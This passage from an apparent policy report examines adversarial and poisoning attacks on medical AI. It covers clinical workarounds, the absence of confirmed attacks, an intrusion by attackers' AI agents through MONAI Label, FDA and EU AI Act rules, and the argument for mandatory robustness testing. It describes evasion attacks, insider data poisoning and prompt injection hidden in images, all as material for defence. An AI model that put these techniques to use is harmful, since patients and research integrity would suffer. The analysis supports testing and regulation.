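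Slee argues that cases like this blur the idea of an attack. An adversarial example is meant to make a model err, while a workaround is meant to correct its error. Laboratory researchers can tell the two apart because they know the right answer, but in a clinic there is often no agreed answer, so the same edit could be either. Slee compares doctors with welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who had to enter clients' details into an automated system that decided on benefits. The caseworkers learned to enter the data in ways that brought decisions closer to their own view of what clients needed.

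Slee concludes from this that treating doctors as the likely attackers means taking the insurer's side in a dispute over money. Slee also objects that the image hashes Finlayson and colleagues proposed would block workarounds as well as fraud, and would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry technicians.

Part of the objection is hard to answer, because robustness preserves a model's output whether or not it is correct. A robust model that wrongly refuses the painkiller will keep refusing when the wording changes slightly, which leaves the patient worse off than a fragile model would.

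However, Finlayson and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this grey area. They describe how the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. They also mention that rotating an image can be enough to change a model's answer, and that a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

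The best reply to Slee is to ask whether the record is still true, which is often easier to settle than whether the model was right. The record stays true if a doctor picks an accurate code, an accurate synonym or an unusual camera angle, but it becomes false if the doctor adds computed noise to a photograph or writes down a symptom the patient doesn't have, and the next doctor may rely on it. Secret edits also hide the model's mistakes from the people who could correct them, while an appeal shows them the mistakes. The doctor may also be wrong, since even a physician who feels certain that a patient needs an opioid can misjudge the risk of addiction.

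The same distinction weakens the complaint about hashes. A hash reveals only changes made after capture, so a dermatologist could still choose the angle and a physician could still choose the words. It would mainly expose edits that make the record false. Slee's concern still applies where appeals are so slow that patients go without treatment, so an insurer that checks for tampering should also give doctors a quick and open way to challenge the model.

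### The record of real attacks

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", but that cruder manipulation was extremely common. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the authors worked, also said that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant impact outside research. In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of no evidence of adversarial or enhancement attacks in brain-based prediction.

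No confirmed case has turned up since, but the evidence for this is thin. A single news search in late 2026 for confirmed attacks on hospital AI returned ten results, and none appeared to describe an adversarial example. The search did not cover AI incident databases or regulators' notices, where a case might appear without reaching the news. Huq and Alves list altered images as a risk of exposed servers, not as something they had observed.

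The closest case in the news is a break-in through MONAI Label, an open-source tool that helps people annotate medical images with AI, often to prepare them for training a model. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) summarises Amazon's findings about the attack, which targeted universities in East Asia. AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in the tool and went from exploring its interface to writing files on a university's server in about 11 minutes. They later gained full control of the server. Amazon inferred that the attacker had broken into a second university in the same way, and attributed the campaign, with moderate confidence, to a China-linked group. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported in November that no fixed version had been released yet.

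With that much control, the intruders could have poisoned the training data by changing the images or labels that later models would learn from. Bureau of AI does not mention any such change. The case matters mostly because it suggests that, if AI agents can find and exploit a new flaw this quickly, breaking into an imaging system no longer requires a skilled human at every step.

### Rare or unnoticed

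The simplest explanation for the lack of cases is that there are few attacks. Every attacker described here has an easier option, such as upcoding, ransomware or routine refusals, that needs no machine learning. There may also be few targets. The mole fraud works only if an insurer lets a classifier influence the payment, and the trial fraud works only if a regulator accepts a model's output as an endpoint. The decoys also suggest that attacks are rare, at least from strangers on the internet.

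But a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they receive a demand for money, whereas an altered mole photograph produces a wrong answer that looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. The skin classifier in the 2018 experiment misclassified roughly one in eight unaltered images. Few hospitals could check whether a suspicious scan had been altered, since Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use digital signatures. Replication studies are rare in brain research, and Wu and colleagues say that scientists in the field also lack awareness of these attacks.

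A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves if detection is poor. Suppose each attack independently has a probability $d$ of being discovered and made public. The chance that $n$ attacks produce no public case at all is

$$(1-d)^n.$$

If half of all attacks came to light, the chance that five attacks would all stay secret would be about 3%. If only one in a hundred did, 100 attacks would leave no public case 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 to lower that chance to 5%. Nobody has measured $d$ for medical models. The lack of public cases is therefore good evidence against thousands of attacks, but weak evidence against a few dozen.

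Attacks by outsiders who tamper with hospital scans seem more likely to be rare than undetected, because attackers can make money from ransomware and the decoys attracted no uploads. The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare in billing and research, where the person with the motive also supplies the data and hardly anyone compares it with an original. Attacks are probably rare there too because other kinds of fraud are easier, but that is a guess based on incentives.

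An insurer that used a melanoma classifier could audit practices by having an independent clinic photograph a random sample of moles again before approving their removal, then running both sets of pictures through the classifier. Differences in lighting and angle would change some results at every practice, so the insurer would investigate only those whose own photographs were classified as melanoma far more often than the independent ones. Such a gap could mean that a practice had altered its pictures or submitted photographs of someone else's mole.

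## What regulators and research institutions require now

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan for cyberattacks, but it lets them decide whether to test their models with adversarial examples. European law names adversarial examples, but that provision does not yet apply to medical devices. Neither law covers models used only in research.

### The security duty in American law

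In the United States, the binding law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers "cyber devices", which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Many AI devices meet that definition. A company applying to sell a cyber device must have processes that give "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must also submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.

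The section does not mention adversarial examples, require a particular test or set a pass mark. It leaves open whether a classifier's sensitivity to small changes counts as a vulnerability. The duty to fix problems suits software bugs better than adversarial examples, because a programmer can usually patch a hole in a login page. Adversarial training only reduces a model's sensitivity, and often makes it somewhat less accurate on unaltered scans.

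An eye camera that runs its model internally and cannot go online is not a cyber device, although a patch on the lens could still fool the model.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, final guidance from February 2026, also covers such offline devices. It is not binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA recommends that manufacturers design for five objectives: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. These objectives apply to AI devices as well as to other software.

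Signing a scan at capture would serve the first objective. None of the five objectives covers what a model does with an image that an authorised user has slightly altered, such as a photograph a dermatologist edits before submitting it. Ordinary security tests miss this too. They may check whether malformed files crash a program, but an adversarial X-ray is a valid file.

One passage in the FDA's guidance could support a stricter reading. The agency considers the exploitation of known vulnerabilities a "reasonably foreseeable" way for a device to fail and wants manufacturers to address it in the design. Researchers have published attacks on diagnostic classifiers since 2018, so a reviewer could reasonably ask a manufacturer about them.

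The FDA bases the amount of evidence it expects on cybersecurity risk, which it separates from the risk of the software itself. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little documentation, while one that controls another device needs much more. By the same logic, a cancer classifier whose mistakes could be fatal may need only modest security documentation if outsiders can hardly reach it. This is a sensible way to judge the risk from intruders, but it could underrate the risk from insiders, who already have access.

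The usual route to market gives manufacturers little extra reason to test their models against adversarial attacks. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them cleared under the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA considers security in that comparison, but if nobody measured the older model's accuracy under attack, the new one has no figure to match.

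### The 2025 draft on AI devices

The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in January 2025, in a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Model evasion is the evasion attack described earlier. Model inversion means working out private training data from a model's behaviour.

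The list mixes attacks with faults that can arise without an attacker. A manufacturer could produce excellent evidence on drift, for instance by retesting its model on new scans every month, and still know nothing about the model's resistance to PGD attacks. The draft sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. It put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda for fiscal year 2026. In April, the head of its device centre, Michelle Tarver, said the centre still planned to issue it, according to MedTech Dive. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company that advises device makers, still described the guidance as a draft on 22 October 2026.

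FDA reviewers seem to be asking for more than the law spells out. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in their questions about threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning. Reviewers asked some of these questions about products with no internet connection and a single USB port. The law firm links the increase to the draft and to a report on machine-learning security by AAMI, a standards body for medical technology. AAMI published the report in 2025, and the FDA has formally recognised it.

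Hogan Lovells advises companies on these submissions, so it sees many of them, but it also benefits if clients expect hard questions. Its examples concern control of the data and access to it, not attacks on a finished model. Even if reviewers ask about evasion, a doctor or hospital choosing between two cleared products would not normally see the answers.

The law lets manufacturers agree with the FDA on a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future modifications and how the company will assess them. Under such a plan, a manufacturer that finds a weakness after launch may be able to retrain the model without a new application. The plan could include adversarial retraining, with limits on how much accuracy the model may lose on unaltered scans. Without those limits, retraining for security could make the device less accurate for patients.

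### The consultation on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that answer patients' questions. According to the agency's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in applications. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

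Under the paper's proposal, a function's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A system that autonomously starts treatment for a stroke ranks as riskier than one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection. Riskier functions would need more evidence, but Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much each risk level requires.

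Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes ten possible elements of a benchmark, a reusable set of tests for the finished product. Two of them bear on robustness:

- **Scope maintenance and boundary adherence** tests whether users can push a device outside its intended role through adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation or a long conversation. A device that refuses too many proper requests also fails.
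- **Robustness, reliability and reproducibility** tests whether answers stay consistent when the tester repeats a question, rewords it, changes the order of the information or prolongs the conversation.

The first would cover at least part of the weakness that Clusmann and colleagues found when they hid instructions in cancer images, if the testers put instructions in images as well as in typed prompts. The second mostly measures ordinary variation. Neither tests the effect of small changes to pixels, and the paper does not cover the conventional image classifiers that make up most of the AI devices on sale.

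The FDA also recognises that its usual approach, testing on a representative sample, may not work for generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A worst-case test doesn't need a representative sample because it searches for failures directly, but the FDA would still need another way to measure ordinary errors.

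The FDA has not decided who will run the benchmark but is considering independent third parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics likes a common benchmark because reviewers could compare scores between products. But a fixed benchmark is badly suited to testing robustness against attacks, since developers can prepare for the attacks it contains. An independent tester would need the freedom to design new attacks for each device.

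### Whether monitoring can replace testing

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the most consequential questions was whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmark, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watching for a decline in performance.

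Innolitics strongly favours the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with it, because the agency has offered similar flexibility before but been reluctant to grant it in practice.

For natural corruptions, Innolitics has a good case. A new scanner that lowers a model's accuracy affects many patients, so the decline should show up in the monitoring data. A targeted attack on a few scans probably would not. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans a month and gets 5% of them wrong. It makes about 500 errors a month, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by

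$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 22.$$

Five more errors caused by an attacker would not stand out from this variation. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of the outputs, they would have about a 5% chance ($1 - 0.99^5$) of seeing any of the five altered scans, and they might mistake what they saw for an ordinary error. Monitoring could reveal fraud on a larger scale, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model with attacks before release.

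Other comments addressed who should set the tests and who should be responsible for the results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls on the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The Chamber wants tests of specific clinical tasks instead of broad claims of "competency", and requirements that rise gradually with risk so that companies don't design products around a category boundary. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

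That argument is strong for robustness because a white-box attack requires the model's parameters, which hospitals seldom have. But a device maker may also lack them if it builds on another company's foundation model. The FDA proposes that foundation-model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to cite, though it would still evaluate the finished device. These filings would help with robustness only if the developer had run relevant attacks and chose to include the results.

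### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than any of the American texts. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

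AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most diagnostic software meets this condition. That body would also check the AI requirements during its normal assessment, so the manufacturer would not need a second approval.

Other articles make the general duty more concrete. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. A hospital could therefore expect to see some result, though the Act does not require the provider to publish it.

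The Act lets providers set their own robustness thresholds. Because robust accuracy depends so heavily on the perturbation budget, a manufacturer could pass by defining its threshold at a small budget. Whether an assessor would accept that depends on standards and the assessor's expertise. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, the kind of mathematics behind certified robustness, but does not specify what budget to use for a chest X-ray.

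Article 15 also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs. That phrase fits an intruder in a hospital network, but it may not cover a dermatologist entitled to submit photographs or a trial sponsor who owns the scans. A manufacturer could argue that its threat model need not include these insiders, even though they are among the most likely attackers.

None of this binds medical devices yet. The original text set a start date of 2 August 2027 for them. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly. Similar requirements could then apply to manufacturers only through device law.

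Until then, the main binding text is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, information security, verification and validation. It does not mention adversarial examples, but an assessor could argue that testing for them has become part of the state of the art.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial inputs | Tests and pass marks |
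|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Binding | Not named | No specific test or pass mark |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | AI covered in general terms | Security testing, no robust-accuracy threshold |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft | Evasion and poisoning named | No robust-accuracy threshold |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Consultation | Adversarial prompts and prompt injection named | Possible benchmark, no pass mark |
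| EU AI Act | Law, not yet applicable to medical devices | Named in Article 15 | Testing required, thresholds set by the provider |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Not named | Verification and validation, no robust-accuracy threshold |

### Biomarkers and trial endpoints

A drug company can use a biomarker in a trial if the regulator accepts the evidence for it in that trial. *Qualification* is a more general approval, in which the FDA reviews the evidence once and then lets drug developers rely on the biomarker for a stated *context of use*, such as selecting patients who are likely to get worse during a trial. Applicants first submit a letter of intent, then a plan and finally the full evidence. The approval covers only the stated use, so a score qualified for selecting patients would need new evidence before developers could use it to judge whether a drug works.

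Many laboratories can use different equipment to measure a conventional biomarker, such as a protein in the blood. An AI-computed score comes only from one model, and a retrained version may score the same slide differently. Anyone who relies on the score therefore also relies on that version of the software and accepts any weakness it has to altered inputs.

The first major case is AIM-MASH, formerly AIM-NASH, a tool made by PathAI. It scores liver biopsies for signs of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which liver fat leads to inflammation and scarring. Trials of MASH drugs often use these scores as endpoints, but pathologists frequently disagree about them. The European Medicines Agency accepted the tool for use in trials in March 2025, and the FDA qualified it that December.

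The evidence for the tool mainly covered accuracy, measured by agreement with expert pathologists, and ordinary variation, measured by how consistent its scores were when the same slides were read again. The decisions do not appear to have relied on tests with deliberately altered slides, although Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had shown in 2022 that small changes can mislead cancer classifiers that read tissue slides.

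The context of use provides some protection, because a pathologist looks at the slide as well as the tool's score and decides whether to accept the score. A sponsor who added adversarial noise would need the pathologist to accept a score that did not match the visible tissue. That could happen in borderline cases, where pathologists disagree and a small shift could change a trial's result. In those cases the trial would depend on the safeguards against dishonest sponsors described earlier, such as an independent laboratory.

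In 2025, the FDA issued a separate draft guidance for AI models that are used in drug applications but have not gone through qualification. It also starts from the context of use, and scales the evidence to how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. By that standard, a model that alone determined a trial's main endpoint would need far more evidence than one whose scores a pathologist checked. A sponsor could include an attack test in that evidence, but would have to choose its own attack budget.

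### Research models

An enhancement attack, such as secretly making small changes to patients' connectomes so that a biomarker looks better, already breaks the rules of publicly funded research in the United States. The federal regulation on research misconduct covers work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Such an attack clearly meets the regulation's definition of falsification, which includes changing data so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately.

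Enforcement usually begins with an allegation, which the university has to assess and, if it has enough substance, investigate. After a well-executed enhancement attack, people may have no reason to make an allegation, because reanalysing the released data confirms the result. The regulation does not require a university to compare a dataset with the original scans before publication.

Funders have concentrated on data sharing. Since January 2023, the NIH has required applicants whose projects will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. Sharing helps against data leakage, but it helps against an enhancement attack only if the shared data include unaltered raw scans.

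Journals rely heavily on reporting checklists. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, includes an item on robustness or sensitivity analysis. Researchers could satisfy that item by training the model several times on different subsets of patients, without testing it against adversarial examples. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, covers where the data came from and whether others can obtain the data and code. Both checklists make a study easier to judge, but they depend on honest answers, and neither sets a minimum accuracy under attack.

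The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Section 524B does not fill it either, because it applies to companies seeking permission to sell a device. The FDA's list of applications covered by section 524B does not include the investigational device exemption, which allows a trial of an unapproved device. The agency's cybersecurity guidance includes separate recommendations for those trials, but they are not binding.

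A connectome model could therefore affect patients before any binding security requirement applied to it. Suppose a university laboratory publishes a model that predicts who will respond to brain stimulation, and a company uses it to choose patients for a trial of a new implant. An ethics committee would review the trial, and the FDA would normally have to approve the use of a risky unapproved implant. Either could ask whether anyone had checked the model's training data against the original scans, but neither section 524B nor the research rules would require them to ask. If the company later applied to sell the model as internet-connected software for selecting patients, section 524B would require it to show that the software was secure, but secure software could still contain a model trained on forged connectomes.

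## The argument for mandatory testing, premise by premise

Gerhart and Iyangar, who poisoned the training images of a skin-lesion classifier, end their 2025 paper with a demand. Gerhart and Iyangar want "mandatory adversarial robustness testing in the regulatory pipeline for medical AI tools", along with standard benchmarks and a certification scheme. Their experiments are too thin to support a law, but the case for one doesn't depend on them. It depends on five premises:

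1. Medical AI models are vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes.
2. Someone could use this vulnerability to harm patients or corrupt research.
3. The available tests measure it well enough to act on.
4. Developers will not test adequately unless a regulator makes them.
5. A requirement would do more good than harm.

How firmly each premise must hold depends on what the rule requires. If developers only have to publish their test results, the test can be rougher than if the results can keep a model off the market.

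### Are the models on sale vulnerable?

By 2019, according to Finlayson and colleagues, researchers had found adversarial examples for essentially every type of machine-learning model they had studied. It is less certain that medical products are vulnerable, because nearly all the medical experiments attacked models that researchers had trained or downloaded themselves.

The experiments also mostly concern deep learning on images. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found that only those on deep learning had considered adversarial attacks. About 90% of that work concerned images, and a single study attacked clinical notes. This probably reflects what researchers chose to try, since attacks also worked on the EEG spellers and the simpler connectome models, which used no deep network.

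*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-imaging models, reports that its team repeatedly offered to test companies' models with attacks. The team explained that a successful attack would help improve a product rather than discredit it, but no company agreed. The team also considered sending altered photographs through the companies' ordinary interfaces, but expected that a dozen near-identical images would attract attention, that the testing would be expensive and that they could not publish the results.

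Manufacturers are therefore partly responsible for the lack of evidence about their products, and it would be odd to let them rely on it. A network trained on private images is harder for an outsider to attack because the outsider has less access. Unless the developer has trained the network to resist attacks, a tester with full access could very probably fool it as easily as the research models.

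### Could anyone use the weakness to do harm?

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who study attacks routinely assume the attacker has access that no real attacker would have. Their main example is a published attack on hospital software that flags staff who open patients' records without good reason. In the attack, a doctor or nurse hides one improper request among others chosen to make it look normal.

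To choose them, the attacker needs full access to the detection model and good knowledge of who has opened which records. A week's log has about 82,500 entries, so knowing even 30% of it means knowing about 24,700. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140. Someone in the IT department might know the rest, but that person could bypass the detector instead.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that hospitals should defend the whole system, not just the model. Attackers usually have to probe a model before they can fool it, and thousands of strange queries are easy to notice.

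This reply works well for scenarios involving strangers and nosy colleagues, but less well for people who supply the data as part of their job. A dermatologist who submits photographs to an insurer, or a company that collects the scans for its own drug trial, doesn't need to break into any system. Either could compute the changes on a substitute model, so there would be no queries to the target model for anyone to notice.

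Insiders could also poison training data. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and report that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are often enough to compromise a model, however large the dataset. In one of their scenarios, an insider adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Their eight main scenarios are projections, not incidents, and they rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. A standard evasion test would probably miss this kind of attack because the tester doesn't know which patients or which hidden mark the model has learned to misread.

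The premise is only that someone could do harm, and this is well supported for insiders who control the data. Nobody has confirmed a real case, but that matters more for weighing a requirement's benefits against its costs.

### Do the tests measure it well enough?

Two testers can run the same attack on the same model and get very different results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image networks. They gave each attack an optimality score, where 100% means it matches the combined best results of all the attacks at every perturbation budget. On small photographs, APGD, a refined version of PGD, scored 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% from another. Gaps like this often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A model tested with the weaker version would look far more robust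 than it is.

Gabriel and Yusuf used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library with the weak version, to audit their chest X-ray model. They ran a different attack, so the 26% figure does not apply. But oddly, the model's accuracy rose from 62% to 64% when they doubled the attack budget from 0.021 to 0.043. With 150 images, that could be chance, or it could be a sign that the one-step attack was missing harmful changes.

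The problem is worse for language models. *Position* (2025) argues that weak evaluations have slowed progress even on small perturbations to images, and that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. A test for hidden instructions in a scan has no agreed limits on the attacker and no standard set of attacks.

Another objection is that the tests measure the wrong thing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that limiting the attacker to tiny changes does not match real security concerns. A dermatologist could, for instance, submit a photograph of another patient's mole, which a test limited to changes smaller than ε would not cover.

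These faults are serious, but a weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is. The tests can therefore show that a model is fragile, though they cannot certify that it is robust.

That is a problem for any rule with a pass mark. If the manufacturer runs the test, a pass mark also gives it a reason to choose the weakest testing software. An independent tester would remove that incentive, but some of the uncertainty would remain.

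### Would developers test anyway?

The public record suggests that many developers would not test robustness unless required to. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. For another third, the evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, which is a convenient but weak check. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 691 cleared devices and found documented safety assessments for 195 (28%).

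A careful manufacturer may be running attack tests and leaving the results out of its public summaries. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* points out that regulators already hold vendors responsible for a certified device and expect an in-depth risk analysis from them. According to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that this analysis include a threat model covering evasion and poisoning.

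But responsibility changes a company's behaviour only if someone can trace the harm back to the company, and an error caused by an attack looks like any other. Testing can also leave a company worse off. A company that finds its model scores 0% under attack has to accept lower accuracy, find another defence or explain to the regulator why it did neither, while a company that never tests avoids that choice. The eye-imaging team's experience of being refused by companies fits this explanation, but it is only one team's experience, and the paper doesn't give the number of companies.

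Buyers could make developers test without any new law. An insurer that uses a melanoma classifier loses money when fraud succeeds, so it has good reason to ask for an attack test before signing a contract. A patient whose scan goes through a hospital's triage software cannot make that demand, and the hospital may not know what to ask for. The premise is therefore strongest where the people an attack would harm have no say in choosing the model.

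### What a robust model costs

Testing need not cost much. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes an automated audit in which an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacked clinical prediction models. Six audits, covering three types of model and two patient datasets, took about 25 minutes, which the paper contrasts with weeks for a manual audit. The 25-minute figure can't be applied to a radiology product, because the models were simpler than those that read scans and each new model needs its own version of the task. Still, the computing time for an attack test costs little compared with developing a medical device.

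Acting on the result can cost more, because adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered scans. Take an invented example. A standard model reads 95% of unaltered scans correctly and 0% of attacked ones. A robust version reads 92% and 60%. If a share $p$ of all scans are attacked, the robust model is right more often only when

$$0.92(1-p) + 0.60p > 0.95(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{0.03}{0.63} \approx 4.8\%.$$

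Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans and someone has altered ten of them. The robust model would read about six of the ten correctly, but it would misread about 300 more of the unaltered scans than the standard model would. Even if the standard model misread every altered scan, the robust model would make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 4.8% of scans. That is nearly one in 20, which is implausible for an ordinary hospital.

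This treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked scan does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even rate becomes

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.60k}.$$

It falls to about 0.5% for $k = 10$ and to about 0.05%, or one scan in 2,000, for $k = 100$. An attacker who picks the victim and the wrong answer could well do more harm than a random error would. But $k$ could also be below 1, because near-invisible noise fools only the software, and a radiologist who reads the same scan still sees the tumour. The type of ordinary error matters too. The robust model's 300 extra errors are a nuisance if they are false alarms that a radiologist dismisses in seconds, but missed cancers would probably do more harm than any likely attack.

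An average rate also doesn't show how concentrated the attacks are. If an insurer deals with 1,000 dermatology practices of equal size and ten of them alter every photograph they submit, the overall rate is 1%, well below the break-even point, but the rate at those ten is 100%. The insurer would do better to find them with an audit than to accept a less accurate model for the other 990.

The value of the 60% depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to change the result for one particular patient would fail six times in ten. But a dishonest dermatologist with a copy of the model can try the attack on every patient's photograph and submit only the ones that work, so every altered photograph that reaches the insurer fools the robust model. The robust model still limits the fraud, because the attack works on only 40 of every 100 photographs, compared with all 100 for the standard model.

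A robust model could also be useful when there is no attacker. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training often improves accuracy on blurred or noisy images. If it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on such images and lowered it by 3 points on the rest, overall accuracy would improve once more than about 13% of scans were blurred or noisy.

This is a reason not to force developers to sell the robust version, but they can still be required to run the test. A hospital that knows its model scores 0% under attack can keep the more accurate model and protect the scans in another way. If signing scans at capture stopped nine attacks in ten, attempts would have to be roughly ten times as common before the robust model became the better choice.

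### Whether to act now or wait

In their 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues consider the question of timing using the procrastination principle, an idea from the history of the internet. The internet's early designers kept the network simple and flexible by leaving many problems for users to solve later, at the network's ends, rather than trying to build in every solution.

In medical AI, the principle gives reasons both for and against acting early. Finlayson and colleagues write that early action could produce more resilient systems, but that it could also lock medicine into the wrong threat models and unwieldy rules. They warn that a rule holding back vulnerable algorithms until they were resilient enough "might do more harm than good", because these algorithms could improve care for millions of people and adequate resilience was not in sight.

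In its summary of the article, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, credits Finlayson and colleagues with suggesting that regulators assess resilience to attacks when they review machine-learning devices. The article makes no such proposal. For the short term, it suggests extending the existing rules for hospital laboratories, for example by having them store a hash of each image at capture. Anyone who cites the article as a call for mandatory testing is relying on the summary. The proposal in the summary is compatible with the article's position, though, since a regulator could measure a model's resilience and still let the company sell it.

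Slee objects that waiting has drawbacks too. If hospitals and insurers install these systems before anyone has worked out what it costs to govern them, the software looks cheaper than it is. The comparison between a doctor's diagnosis and a machine's then favours the machine, which benefits its vendor, and the governance costs come later. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical IT systems are notoriously difficult to update, which is another reason to worry about delay.

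Seven years later, some of the reasons for waiting have weakened. The United States had authorised more than 1,300 AI devices by the end of 2025, so medical AI is no longer in its early days. Researchers also know much more about how to run an attack test and how to spot a bad one. Other reasons still hold. Nobody has confirmed a real attack, so any threat model is still partly a guess, and making a model more robust still tends to make it less accurate. Holding back every vulnerable model would therefore still be a bad idea, but the case for measuring the vulnerability is stronger than it was.

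### The evidence that devices lack already

A regulator that adds an attack test also has to consider what else it doesn't require. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026) searched public records for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
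|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Most trials across all device types measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health.

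The search relied on public registries and FDA summaries, some of which were unavailable, so it will have missed studies that companies kept private or never registered. Even if it missed nine of every ten outcome studies, only about 2% of devices would have one. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with other devices, so it is unclear whether AI devices are less likely to have outcome studies.

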